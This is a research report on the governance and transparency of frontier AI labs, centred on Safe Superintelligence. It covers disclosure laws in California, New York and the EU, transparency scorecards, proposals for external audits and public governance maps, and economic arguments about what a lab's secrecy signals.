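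- **A safety policy**, on SSI's website, in archived copies of it, and in any filings that the law requires.

### The file as of early December 2026

| Claim | Best source | Date | Grade | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, Gross and Levy founded SSI | Their announcement, in Hetzner | June 2024 | Company statement, undisputed | A credible claim by another founder |
| Sutskever is chief executive | Joint release with Nvidia | July 2026 | Confirmed | A later notice or a newer state filing |
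| Levy is president | Safe Superintelligence | July 2025 | Company statement | A later notice |
| Gross left on 29 June 2025 | Safe Superintelligence | July 2025 | Company statement | A different date from Gross or in a filing |
| 10 employees | Executives' interview with Reuters | September 2024 | Company statement | Payroll or insurance records |
| About 20 employees | The Wall Street Journal | March 2025 | Press report | The same |
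| Over 50 employees | Globes | August 2026 | Press report without a source | The same, or a count from SSI |
| Rules on phones and profiles | The Wall Street Journal | March 2025 | Unnamed-source report | A named employee's account |
| $1 billion raised | Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | Company statement | A charter with too few shares in that round |
| Valuation of $5 billion | Reuters | September 2024 | Unnamed-source report | Share price and share count |
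| $2 billion raised at $32 billion | Reuters, in Inshorts | April 2025 | Unnamed-source report | The charter's figures for that round |
| Nvidia invested in 2026 | Joint release with Nvidia | July 2026 | Confirmed | A later statement that the deal had fallen through |
| Nvidia's investment was $5 billion | Bloomberg; Seetharaman | July 2026 | Well reported, if the sources were separate | An itemised filing by Nvidia |
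| About $8 billion raised in all | Sum of the three rounds | July 2026 | Inference | Evidence of another round |
| Board, legal form, share classes | None yet | – | Unknown | – |
| Safety policy | None yet | – | Unknown | – |
| First model due in August 2026 | Gavin Baker, an investor | August 2026 | Counterparty statement about a plan | The date passed without a reported launch |

### The launch predicted for August 2026

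In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Globes lists Atreides among SSI's investors, so Baker may have known the company's plans, but he also had a reason to create excitement about them.

A launch would have been a change for a lab that describes itself as "straight-shot", meaning it intends to build superintelligence without releasing lesser products first. But it was possible, since Sutskever had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually.

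On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, wrote that he had just received access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He didn't name the lab. 机器之心 connected the post to SSI because a16z had invested in SSI. But a16z has also invested in other labs, including Thinking Machines Lab, so the connection was a guess. The commentator Andrew Curran added what he called an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends.

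A day later, Globes published a more detailed story. Baker's forecast had become a launch "by early next week". An unnamed researcher at the University of Toronto had reportedly tried a model from an anonymous company and found that it remembered everything he had written in 15 years. The newspaper described SSI's apparent solution as a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its answers, would change while it read a document. It hedged some of these claims and noted that Sutskever had said nothing. Still, nobody with first-hand knowledge of the model had said publicly that it was SSI's.

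News searches in early December 2026 found no report of a launch. SSI may have postponed it or limited the model to private testers, or Baker may have misunderstood the plan. His remark is still evidence that an investor expected a release in August. The descriptions of the model's memory and changing weights will not be evidence about SSI until the company or a named tester connects that model to the lab.

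## What disclosure laws, scorecards and audits add

It is unclear whether Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has to publish a safety policy. Company and securities law don't require one, but California, New York and the European Union now have separate laws for developers of the most capable AI models. Researchers also score labs on what they publish, and two proposals from 2026 would let outsiders check decisions that labs make in private.

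### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law that also protects some whistleblowers, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are developers that, together with their affiliates (companies under common control), had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

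New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the wording of California's law and both of its thresholds. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models have extra duties and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet them.

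| | California | New York | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Large developers publish a safety framework that covers internal governance | The same, with more detail | Signatories assign responsibility for risks at several levels of management |
| Responsible persons | No names required | Three contacts for officials | Developers outside the EU appoint a representative there |
| Ownership | Nothing | Large developers list their main owners | Nothing |
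| Published | The framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The same, and a list of developers that have filed their owners | A summary of the training data; summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Only for officials | Incident reports, risks from internal use | The same, and possibly the owners | Full safety framework and model reports |

None of these laws requires a lab to publish the name of the person who can stop a release. One of the ten topics SB 53 lists for the framework is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation". A lab could probably comply by describing a committee without naming its members or explaining who can overrule it. The EU code is more demanding because signatories have to separate the people who manage systemic risks from those who oversee and check that work. The code calls the managers' role "systemic risk ownership", a term unrelated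 to owning shares.

A published framework is a company's own statement, but California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its framework or misleads people about complying with it. A specific promise in a framework is therefore better evidence than the same promise in an interview. The penalties are small, though. California's maximum equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, and New York's maximum is $3 million for repeat violations.

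State officials receive much of the information that outsiders most want to read. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

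Developers may also black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish. As far as they safely can, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. Those explanations are worth saving because they show that a particular record exists.

### New York's ownership statement

New York does require private labs to disclose their owners, at least to the state. Under New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement contains:

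- every name under which the company does business;
- its main address and all its New York offices;
- if the company or its ultimate parent is private, everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the previous five years;
- three people whom officials can contact.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

It is unclear whether the public will be able to see who owns the labs. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list could contain only company names, but the Act excludes only the contact details from publication, which may imply that the office can publish the rest of each filing. The Act exempts reports on incidents and internal use from public records law, but the exemption doesn't mention ownership statements. From January, an outsider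 could therefore request a lab's ownership statement under the state's Freedom of Information Law, although the lab might object that its ownership is confidential business information.

Even a public list would be incomplete. The Act requires the owners' names but not the size of their stakes or their voting rights, though the office can ask for more. An investor with a 4.9% stake would not be listed. OpenAI's statement should name at least the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake is well above 5%.

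Anthropic's statement will probably contain less, because a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. No shareholder owns half of Anthropic, but the founders' company holds a share with 50.1% of the general vote. The Act doesn't define "interest", so it isn't clear whether votes without a claim on profits count. Anthropic's prospectus already discloses the founders' votes, so this ambiguity would matter more at a listed company whose filing disclosed less.

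A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.08% of the revenue of any company the rule covers.

### A lab with no revenue and no product

Suppose an invented lab has raised $5 billion and released nothing, and nobody outside knows how much computing power it has used. Money from investors isn't revenue, so the lab can't be a large developer unless a company with enough revenue controls it. In California and New York, its duties would depend on facts that outsiders can't see:

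| The lab's situation | What it must publish | What it must tell officials |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | Nothing | Nothing |
| A model above 10^26, no release | Nothing | Critical safety incidents |
| The same model, released, with revenue still below the threshold | A short report on its release date, languages, intended uses and similar basics | Critical safety incidents |
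| The same, after a year with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and risk summaries for each new frontier model | Also risks from internal use and, in New York, its owners |

In the first two situations, an outsider sees no documents. The same would be true if the lab had broken the law, so an outsider cannot tell from the lack of a framework how much computing power the lab has used.

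The revenue test also takes effect late. If the lab released its first model in March 2027 and earned $600 million by December, it would become a large developer only in 2028. The European Commission would probably learn of the model sooner, because a developer has to notify it within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk. But the AI Act generally doesn't apply to a model that never enters the EU market.

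SSI has no revenue and no reported controlling parent, so neither state requires it to publish a safety policy, no matter how much computing power it has used.

New York's original test might have covered such a lab, even if it had never sold anything. The test defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. Outsiders would still have struggled to tell whether a lab met the original test, since private labs seldom publish their computing bills.

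### How well operations identify frontier models

A developer can calculate in advance how many operations it plans to use, which makes them a convenient legal threshold. An outsider has to estimate them:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations after 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 50,000 chips it would take about 58 days. A press release might reveal how many chips the lab bought, but probably not how many it used to train one model or for how long.

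Outsiders seem to have overestimated these numbers for Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his fellow cofounder Sam McCandlish made the same point and said that many of the models had used far less.

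The count apparently includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that both state laws also count, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If Anthropic's figures are right, most of its 2026 models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model, and neither state would require a report when the company releases one of them.

The laws still apply to Anthropic if it has ever trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. Another user replied to backslashN that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. But another lab could apparently build a leading model and stay below the American threshold, perhaps while exceeding the European one. Anthropic's figures come from the company, and outsiders can't check them.

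By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the thresholds in the state's law. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company. Revenue is easy to verify for a listed company but not for a private one. The amount of money raised would be a better test for a lab like SSI, because even the lowest estimate of its total would show that it has large resources.

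Some researchers have proposed measuring the model instead of the computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Anthropic responded by publishing its own record, which included three unreleased models dated August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model. Outsiders learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish it, since the legally required reports on internal use are confidential.

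### What the federal bills would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally.
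- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before the release of an advanced model and would rely on independent organisations to verify its safety.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would help most with a lab that releases nothing, because officials could test its internal models. The definitions Congress adopts would determine whether the act covers a lab with no revenue, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe cover testing and controlling models, but not who owns the companies.

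### What scorecards measure

Scorecards compare what companies have already published and sometimes lead them to publish more. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
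| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average had been 58 in 2024. New indicators and the companies added in 2025 may explain part of the fall, but some companies scored in both years also did much worse. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, so it helps to save a copy of any useful disclosure.

The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the index. Wan's team asked each company for a report on its practices. It scored six companies without one, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using information it gathered itself. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. They may be more open, or they may only know better where to find the relevant information.

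The index is of limited use for studying ownership and control. Its indicators mostly cover the model, from the data and computing power used to build it to its effects on users, so a lab could score well without revealing its share classes or main investors.

The AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies in six areas, one of which is governance and accountability. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

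Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined governance more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The frameworks often left out who was in charge. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer's, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto.

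Companies seem able to describe their governance better without new research. The median score for governance was 20%, but a company that matched the best competitor on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. That gap was the largest in any part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still developing.

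### Why the most secretive labs have no score

SSI appears in none of these scorecards. The transparency index scores a company on its flagship model. The framework study could only include companies that had published a framework, so its lowest score went to Cohere, which had published one, rather than to a lab that had published nothing.

The averages therefore probably make the industry look more open than it is, and a missing score should never be treated as an average one. If the ten companies that Wan's team contacted but didn't score had each received 10 points, the average for all 23 would have been about 27 instead of 41. This is only an illustration, because some of the ten may have been missing for reasons other than secrecy.

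A high score shows that a company has published something, not that what it published is true. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ from its documents, and that they scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. A lab could earn points for having a chief risk officer even if the chief executive always ignored that officer's advice.

The evidence behind a scorecard is often its most useful part. Stelling's team recorded quotations and reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. An observer can find a lab's exact words there about who approves a release, then check whether the framework has changed since and grade the passage as a company statement.

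### What auditors could check in private

An auditor can examine records that a lab has good reasons not to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify labs' safety and security claims and compare the labs' practices with relevant standards. The auditors would need secure access to staff, model internals, governance records and records of how the lab allocates computing power.

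The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | How far auditors depend on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They rely heavily on what it provides and mainly assess one system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline |
| 2 | They see more private information, rely less on its statements and assess the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
| 3 | They take less on trust than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
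| 4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a lab says its safety committee can block a release. At level 1, an auditor might confirm that the lab's rules give the committee this power. At level 2, the auditor could also read the committee's minutes, compare them with release dates and interview members without their managers present. If the committee objected in May and the model came out in June, the auditor could find out who overruled it. But the lab might have withheld some of the minutes, and only the highest level is meant to rule out that kind of deception.

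An audit could cover models that a lab uses only internally. The auditor could give the board a full report and publish a shorter version, so the lab wouldn't have to make its research public. Protecting research is therefore a weak reason to refuse an audit. But SSI would first have to make a testable claim, because "a safe superintelligence" sets no standard for a model to meet.

Such audits wouldn't normally establish who owns a lab, because they focus on safety and security. But an auditor might need to read a shareholder agreement or a supplier's contract if it affected who could overrule a safety decision.

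The company usually pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want other ways to pay for audits. They treat each finding as temporary, because a lab can change its models or software within days. A reader should note an audit's date and scope as well as its conclusion.

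### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They have also promised to set up independent committees by 31 January 2027 to review whether they are keeping their agreement with the government, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026).

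A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the agreement "nonbinding". IT之家 notes that the government and the companies haven't fully defined the "key areas" that the companies' new controls will monitor. In January, an observer may be able to confirm that a company has hired an auditor. To judge the audit's value, the observer would also need to know its scope, what the auditor can see and who decides what to publish. SSI and Thinking Machines Lab aren't part of the agreement.

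Anthropic has announced a more specific plan in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company says it will place evaluators from several organisations inside its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how Anthropic allocates its computing power. This is still only a plan, and a public statement from one of the evaluators describing the access it received would be much stronger evidence.

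### Publishing a map of who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators who can inspect a lab and issue warnings still can't stop it from acting. They want each lab to have an independent supervisor with the power to halt certain actions, which would require a contract and eventually a law. But they suggest that labs start with documents they can publish without anyone else's agreement.

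One is a governance map, which shows who holds each important power, who can override that person and who must hear about it. An invented lab's map might contain these entries:

| Power | Holder | Who can override it | Who must be told | Last used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Head of safety, by name | Chief executive | The board, within a day | Tested 3 March 2027 |
| Block a release | Safety committee, with a named chair | Board majority | The outside evaluators | Never |
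| Dismiss the chief executive | Board majority | Nobody | Shareholders | Never |

The other is a decision register, which the lab would fill in before it acts. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether the lab could still reverse it. The lab would later add the outcome. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name. Only the supervisor would see the evidence and the names of the people who objected, so that junior staff could object safely.

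Rosenbacke and colleagues want every answer to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the lab has used or tested. If the stop has never been used or tested, the lab should say so. They also propose publishing how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap between the two would be a warning sign, though the length of a check doesn't establish its quality.

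Outsiders could verify only part of this. The lab's charter and bylaws might confirm the entry on dismissing the chief executive, but the other two entries would remain company statements. Outsiders could also compare the register with public events, since a model released without an entry would reveal a gap. But they couldn't tell whether the lab had added an objection afterwards or left out a decision that nobody outside knew about. A supervisor would need the original logs and their timestamps to check that.

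A large developer could make its map more credible by including it in the framework California requires, because it would then risk a penalty for misleading people about whether it follows the map.

Publishing a map could show outsiders whom to pressure, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that labs will have to keep some details private. Three of the four also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if labs adopt the idea.

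A map would give auditors specific claims to test. For the invented lab, an auditor could check the log of the March test, ask the head of safety whether the training run stopped, and find out whether anyone had restarted it. The lab could then publish the result without releasing the log.

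## How secrecy affects trust and accountability

AI labs have good reasons to keep some things secret, but most of those reasons concern research and staff. Hiding who sits on the board or who can dismiss the chief executive needs a separate justification.

### The case for secrecy

Theft is probably the most serious concern. A model's weights are a file, so a spy who copies it gets the model without paying for its training. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez it was "quite plausible" that China would steal an American lab's weights, and said the two countries hack each other constantly. Harmless-looking details, such as which engineers look after the weights, can also help an attacker by showing whom to bribe or deceive.

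A list of directors or share classes would be of little use to a thief. The case for naming the person who can stop a training run is less clear, but a lab could name only the senior executive accountable for that decision.

The commercial case for secrecy is limited in a similar way. A rival who learns that a training method works can skip months of failed experiments, and a company that publishes a trade secret loses the legal protection for it. These risks could justify publishing no research at all, but not hiding a charter when anyone can buy a copy from Delaware. Investment contracts often mix control rights with prices and targets, but a lab can black out the sensitive numbers, as Anthropic did with Google's revenue targets.

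Keeping researchers' names private makes poaching harder. A small lab can lose much of its expertise if a rival hires a few important researchers, and Thinking Machines Lab lost several key employees to OpenAI within a week. Rivals probably know many of the researchers already, from conferences and joint papers, so hiding their names may only help a little. Employees' safety is a better reason to keep their names private. But a lab can publish its total headcount without identifying anyone, and Britain already requires companies to name their directors in a free public register.

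Some people argue that secrecy protects the public, because announcing a breakthrough shows rivals that it is possible, and they may skip safety checks as they hurry to match it. Kokotajlo used to hold this view, but in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he writes that he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out what American labs are doing, and compares the labs to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison is weaker for rival companies, which have no intelligence service and may still learn something from an announcement.

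Disclosing facts about governance hardly affects the AI race. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a lab can publish them without revealing anything about its capabilities. Funding is a partial exception, because rivals can estimate from a $5 billion round how large a training run the lab could afford.

A lab that publishes facts about its governance invites more scrutiny and may have to admit something awkward, such as that nobody can dismiss the founder. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of the most advanced projects to hide their progress, partly because they fear a public backlash or a government shutdown. This is a critic's prediction about motives, but a lab that wanted to avoid outside interference would have a reason to hide its governance as well as its research.

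### What silence signals

According to a well-known argument in economics, secrecy should end on its own. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces this argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

Suppose every lab knows its own quality, such as the strength of its safeguards, on a scale from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A lab can prove its score for free but can't fake it. If every lab stayed silent, outsiders would assume each one scored 50, the average, so every lab above 50 would gain by proving its score. The remaining silent labs would then average 25, so those above 25 would prove their scores too. This "unraveling" continues until only the lowest-scoring lab has nothing to gain from disclosure, and outsiders take silence to mean the lowest quality.

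In practice, proof usually costs something. Let c be the cost, measured on the same scale, and t the quality below which labs stay silent. Silent labs range from 0 to t, so outsiders value them at t/2. A lab exactly at t does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If proof costs c, labs with a quality below 2c therefore stay silent, and outsiders value them at c. For example, if proof costs 20, labs below 40 stay silent and outsiders value them at 20. A lab with a quality of 50 keeps 30 after paying for proof, which is more than the 20 it would get by staying silent. A lab with a quality of 30 would keep only 10, so it stays silent even though it is better than outsiders assume.

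The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Labs that stay silent | Average value outsiders give a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is free | Only the worst | 0 |
| Proof costs 20 | Below 40 | 20 |
| Proof costs half the labs 5 and the other half 35, and outsiders can't tell which | Below 30 and below 60 | 25 |
| Proof costs 20, and half of outsiders assume a silent lab is average | Below 60 | 40 |
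| Proof costs 20, and the founder's reputation rules out a quality below 60 | All | 80 |
| Nobody can verify a claim | All, in effect | 50 |

If nobody can verify a claim, a weak lab can make it as easily as a strong one, so outsiders learn nothing from whether a lab makes it. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promises safety, but outsiders can't currently verify that promise. They could check a charter, so they learn more from a lab's silence about its charter than from its silence about how safe a future model will be.

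When labs stay silent, outsiders can't tell a good lab that would lose a lot by disclosing from a poor one that would lose little. In the table's example, a lab with a quality of 55 that would lose 35 by disclosing stays silent, and outsiders value it at 25. If they knew how much each lab would lose, they would value silent labs at 35 where the loss was large and at only 5 where it was small. Revealing research can destroy a lab's advantage, while publishing a charter does it almost no harm, so outsiders should be much more suspicious of silence about governance than of silence about research.

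A founder's reputation can take the place of evidence. Suppose Ilya Sutskever's record convinces investors that the quality of SSI's research is at least 60. They would value a silent SSI at 80, the midpoint between 60 and 100. Even a perfect lab would keep only 80 after paying for proof, so it would gain nothing by disclosing, and a lab that deserved 60 would also be valued at 80 if it stayed silent. Dranove and Jin describe brands as a common substitute for disclosure, because companies build them through long experience and at considerable expense. But Sutskever's research record is poor evidence of how well SSI's governance would limit his power.

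The argument also assumes that people think about what a company hasn't told them. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers not to be suspicious enough, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. People rarely get such feedback about AI labs, because hidden facts may take years to come out, if they ever do. The game didn't involve AI companies, so it can't show how strongly people react to a real lab's silence.

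Real markets often fail to unravel too. Dranove and Jin mention restaurants that didn't display their hygiene reports until regulators made them. They also mention cigarette makers that avoided discussing long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the discussion would have hurt the whole industry. Companies may also fear that publishing a good result now will oblige them to publish a worse one later.

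A private lab may not need to convince the public of its quality. If it raises money from a few funds, it can prove its quality to them in private, and it loses little by telling the public nothing unless customers or potential employees care. Outsiders may therefore learn very little from its public silence about what its investors have seen.

If cost were the only reason labs stayed silent, a law forcing every lab to disclose would be wasteful. When disclosure costs 20, 60% of labs disclose voluntarily, so the average cost across all labs is 12. A mandate would raise that average to 20 without making any lab better. Dranove and Jin credit this result to the economist Boyan Jovanovic. The result fits AI labs badly, because disclosure could also help a regulator stop a dangerous release or protect people who never buy anything from the lab.

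They also warn, more relevantly, that a company that has to publish every test result may run fewer tests. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. An AI lab could likewise run fewer tests for dangerous abilities if it had to publish all the results. This problem doesn't apply to a duty to name its directors, because a lab already knows who they are.

### Who can question a lab

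People can trust a lab even if it isn't accountable to anyone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a journalist, or an institution, such as a court or a parliament. Publishing information doesn't create accountability by itself, because there may be no forum that examines it.

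Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but the definition also works for companies. Consider an invented private lab with no public shareholders, no customers and no published commitments:

| Possible forum | Can it demand an explanation? | What can it do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors | Yes, if their contracts allow it | Refuse more money, sue or use any votes they have |
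| The board | Yes | Dismiss the chief executive, unless the founder controls the board |
| Employees | Only informally | Resign, or report certain dangers to officials |
| Regulators | Only where a law covers the lab | Impose the penalties in that law |
| Courts | Only if someone with a right to sue brings a case | Order the lab to pay or to change its conduct |
| Journalists and the public | No | Create bad publicity |

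The last row would be stronger if the lab had customers. Bovens explains that the forum asking the questions doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Journalists likewise often depend on customers and public shareholders to react to what they report. If a lab has neither, an exposé can still put off recruits and future investors, but it probably does the lab less harm.

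Published commitments give outsiders a standard for judging a lab's conduct. If a lab changed an unpublished safety policy, outsiders could not say that it had broken a promise.

The people who can question a lab may also push it in the wrong direction. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* written before Anthropic's prospectus, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but left themselves open to pressure from "superstakeholders". These are groups with large stakes in a company's future profits, such as employees paid in stock and suppliers that invest. According to the chapter, Microsoft and OpenAI's employees used such power in 2023 to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal.

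The same chapter finds a gap in who can enforce Anthropic's trust. Shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not those who allowed unsafe, profitable decisions, and the public can't sue at all. A lab can therefore be fully accountable to its investors for how it spends their money without being accountable to anyone for the risks it creates for other people.

A forum also has to be willing to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

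### When openness helps trust

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that deception, not secrecy, undermines trust, and that companies and governments are wrong to treat openness as a cure for mistrust. People trust their relatives and doctors without wanting to know everything about them. More openness can make people less honest, because they may "massage the truth" when they know their words will become public. It can also give readers a mass of material that they have no way to sort.

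O'Neill also doesn't think that more trust is always good. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who cheated hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. More trust would only have helped him. People should aim to trust those who are honest, competent and reliable, and to distrust those who aren't.

O'Neill's argument is a good defence of a lab that simply declines to describe its research, since the lab deceives nobody. It doesn't excuse secrecy that misleads. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, made former employees look more satisfied than some of them were.

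O'Neill writes that people can place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to its source and check it, so her argument doesn't imply that labs should publish nothing. By 2017 she had turned this into a practical standard that requires readers to be able to get, understand and assess the information.

Anthropic's prospectus only partly meets the standard. Anyone can read and check it, but few people will work out how the share classes and agreements fit together. A short governance map with the charter attached would contain far less information, but more people could use it.

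Bommasani and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase public trust, and recommend a policy of "trust but verify". The survey they cite can't test that expectation, because it asked people how they felt about generative AI, not about the companies that build it. It is also three years old. Of the 1,500 Californians surveyed in 2023, 48% were worried or pessimistic and 38% were optimistic or excited.

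O'Neill also doubts that polls measure trust well, because people often say they distrust a service and then rely on it. Their behavior is better evidence, as long as they have a choice. If someone stops using a chatbot, that is some evidence about their trust in it. But people can't opt out of the risks a lab creates for everyone, so carrying on as usual doesn't show that they trust the lab.

A better study would show people governance documents from labs with strong safeguards and labs with weak ones, and show a comparison group only a press release. If the documents raised trust in both kinds of lab equally, publication would have made people more trusting but no better at judging which labs deserve trust. If trust rose for the strong labs and fell for the weak ones, the documents would have helped people judge correctly, which is what O'Neill wants. Neither the Californian survey nor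 the experiment by Jin and colleagues tests whether such documents have this effect.

### Relying on investors who have seen inside

When a lab shows its work only to investors, the public may treat their investment as an endorsement. Nvidia, for example, saw some of SSI's closely guarded research before it invested. That trust has some basis, since an investor with good engineers and money at risk has reason to look carefully.

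But investors look for profit, so they may learn that a method works and that customers will pay for it without asking whether the lab could control the resulting model. They may also see only what the lab wants to show them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) begins with a company's officers giving an investor an audited statement, a forecast reviewed by the company's own bankers and an impressive demonstration. All of it could be accurate and still leave out the most important problem.

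The public also hears mainly from investors who chose to invest. Suppose five funds examine a lab whose true quality is 50, and their honest estimates are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If only the fund with the highest estimate invests, the public hears only its opinion, which is 20 points too high. Dranove and Jin describe the same bias in ratings. A seller that can approach several agencies and publish only the best rating will look better than it is, even if every agency is honest.

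Payment can distort a proxy's judgement, as it can an auditor's. Bond issuers, for example, choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. A good reputation may not prevent this. Dranove and Jin cite research in which certifiers start out accurate and later exploit the trust they have earned, because outsiders need a long time to tell an honest mistake from manipulation.

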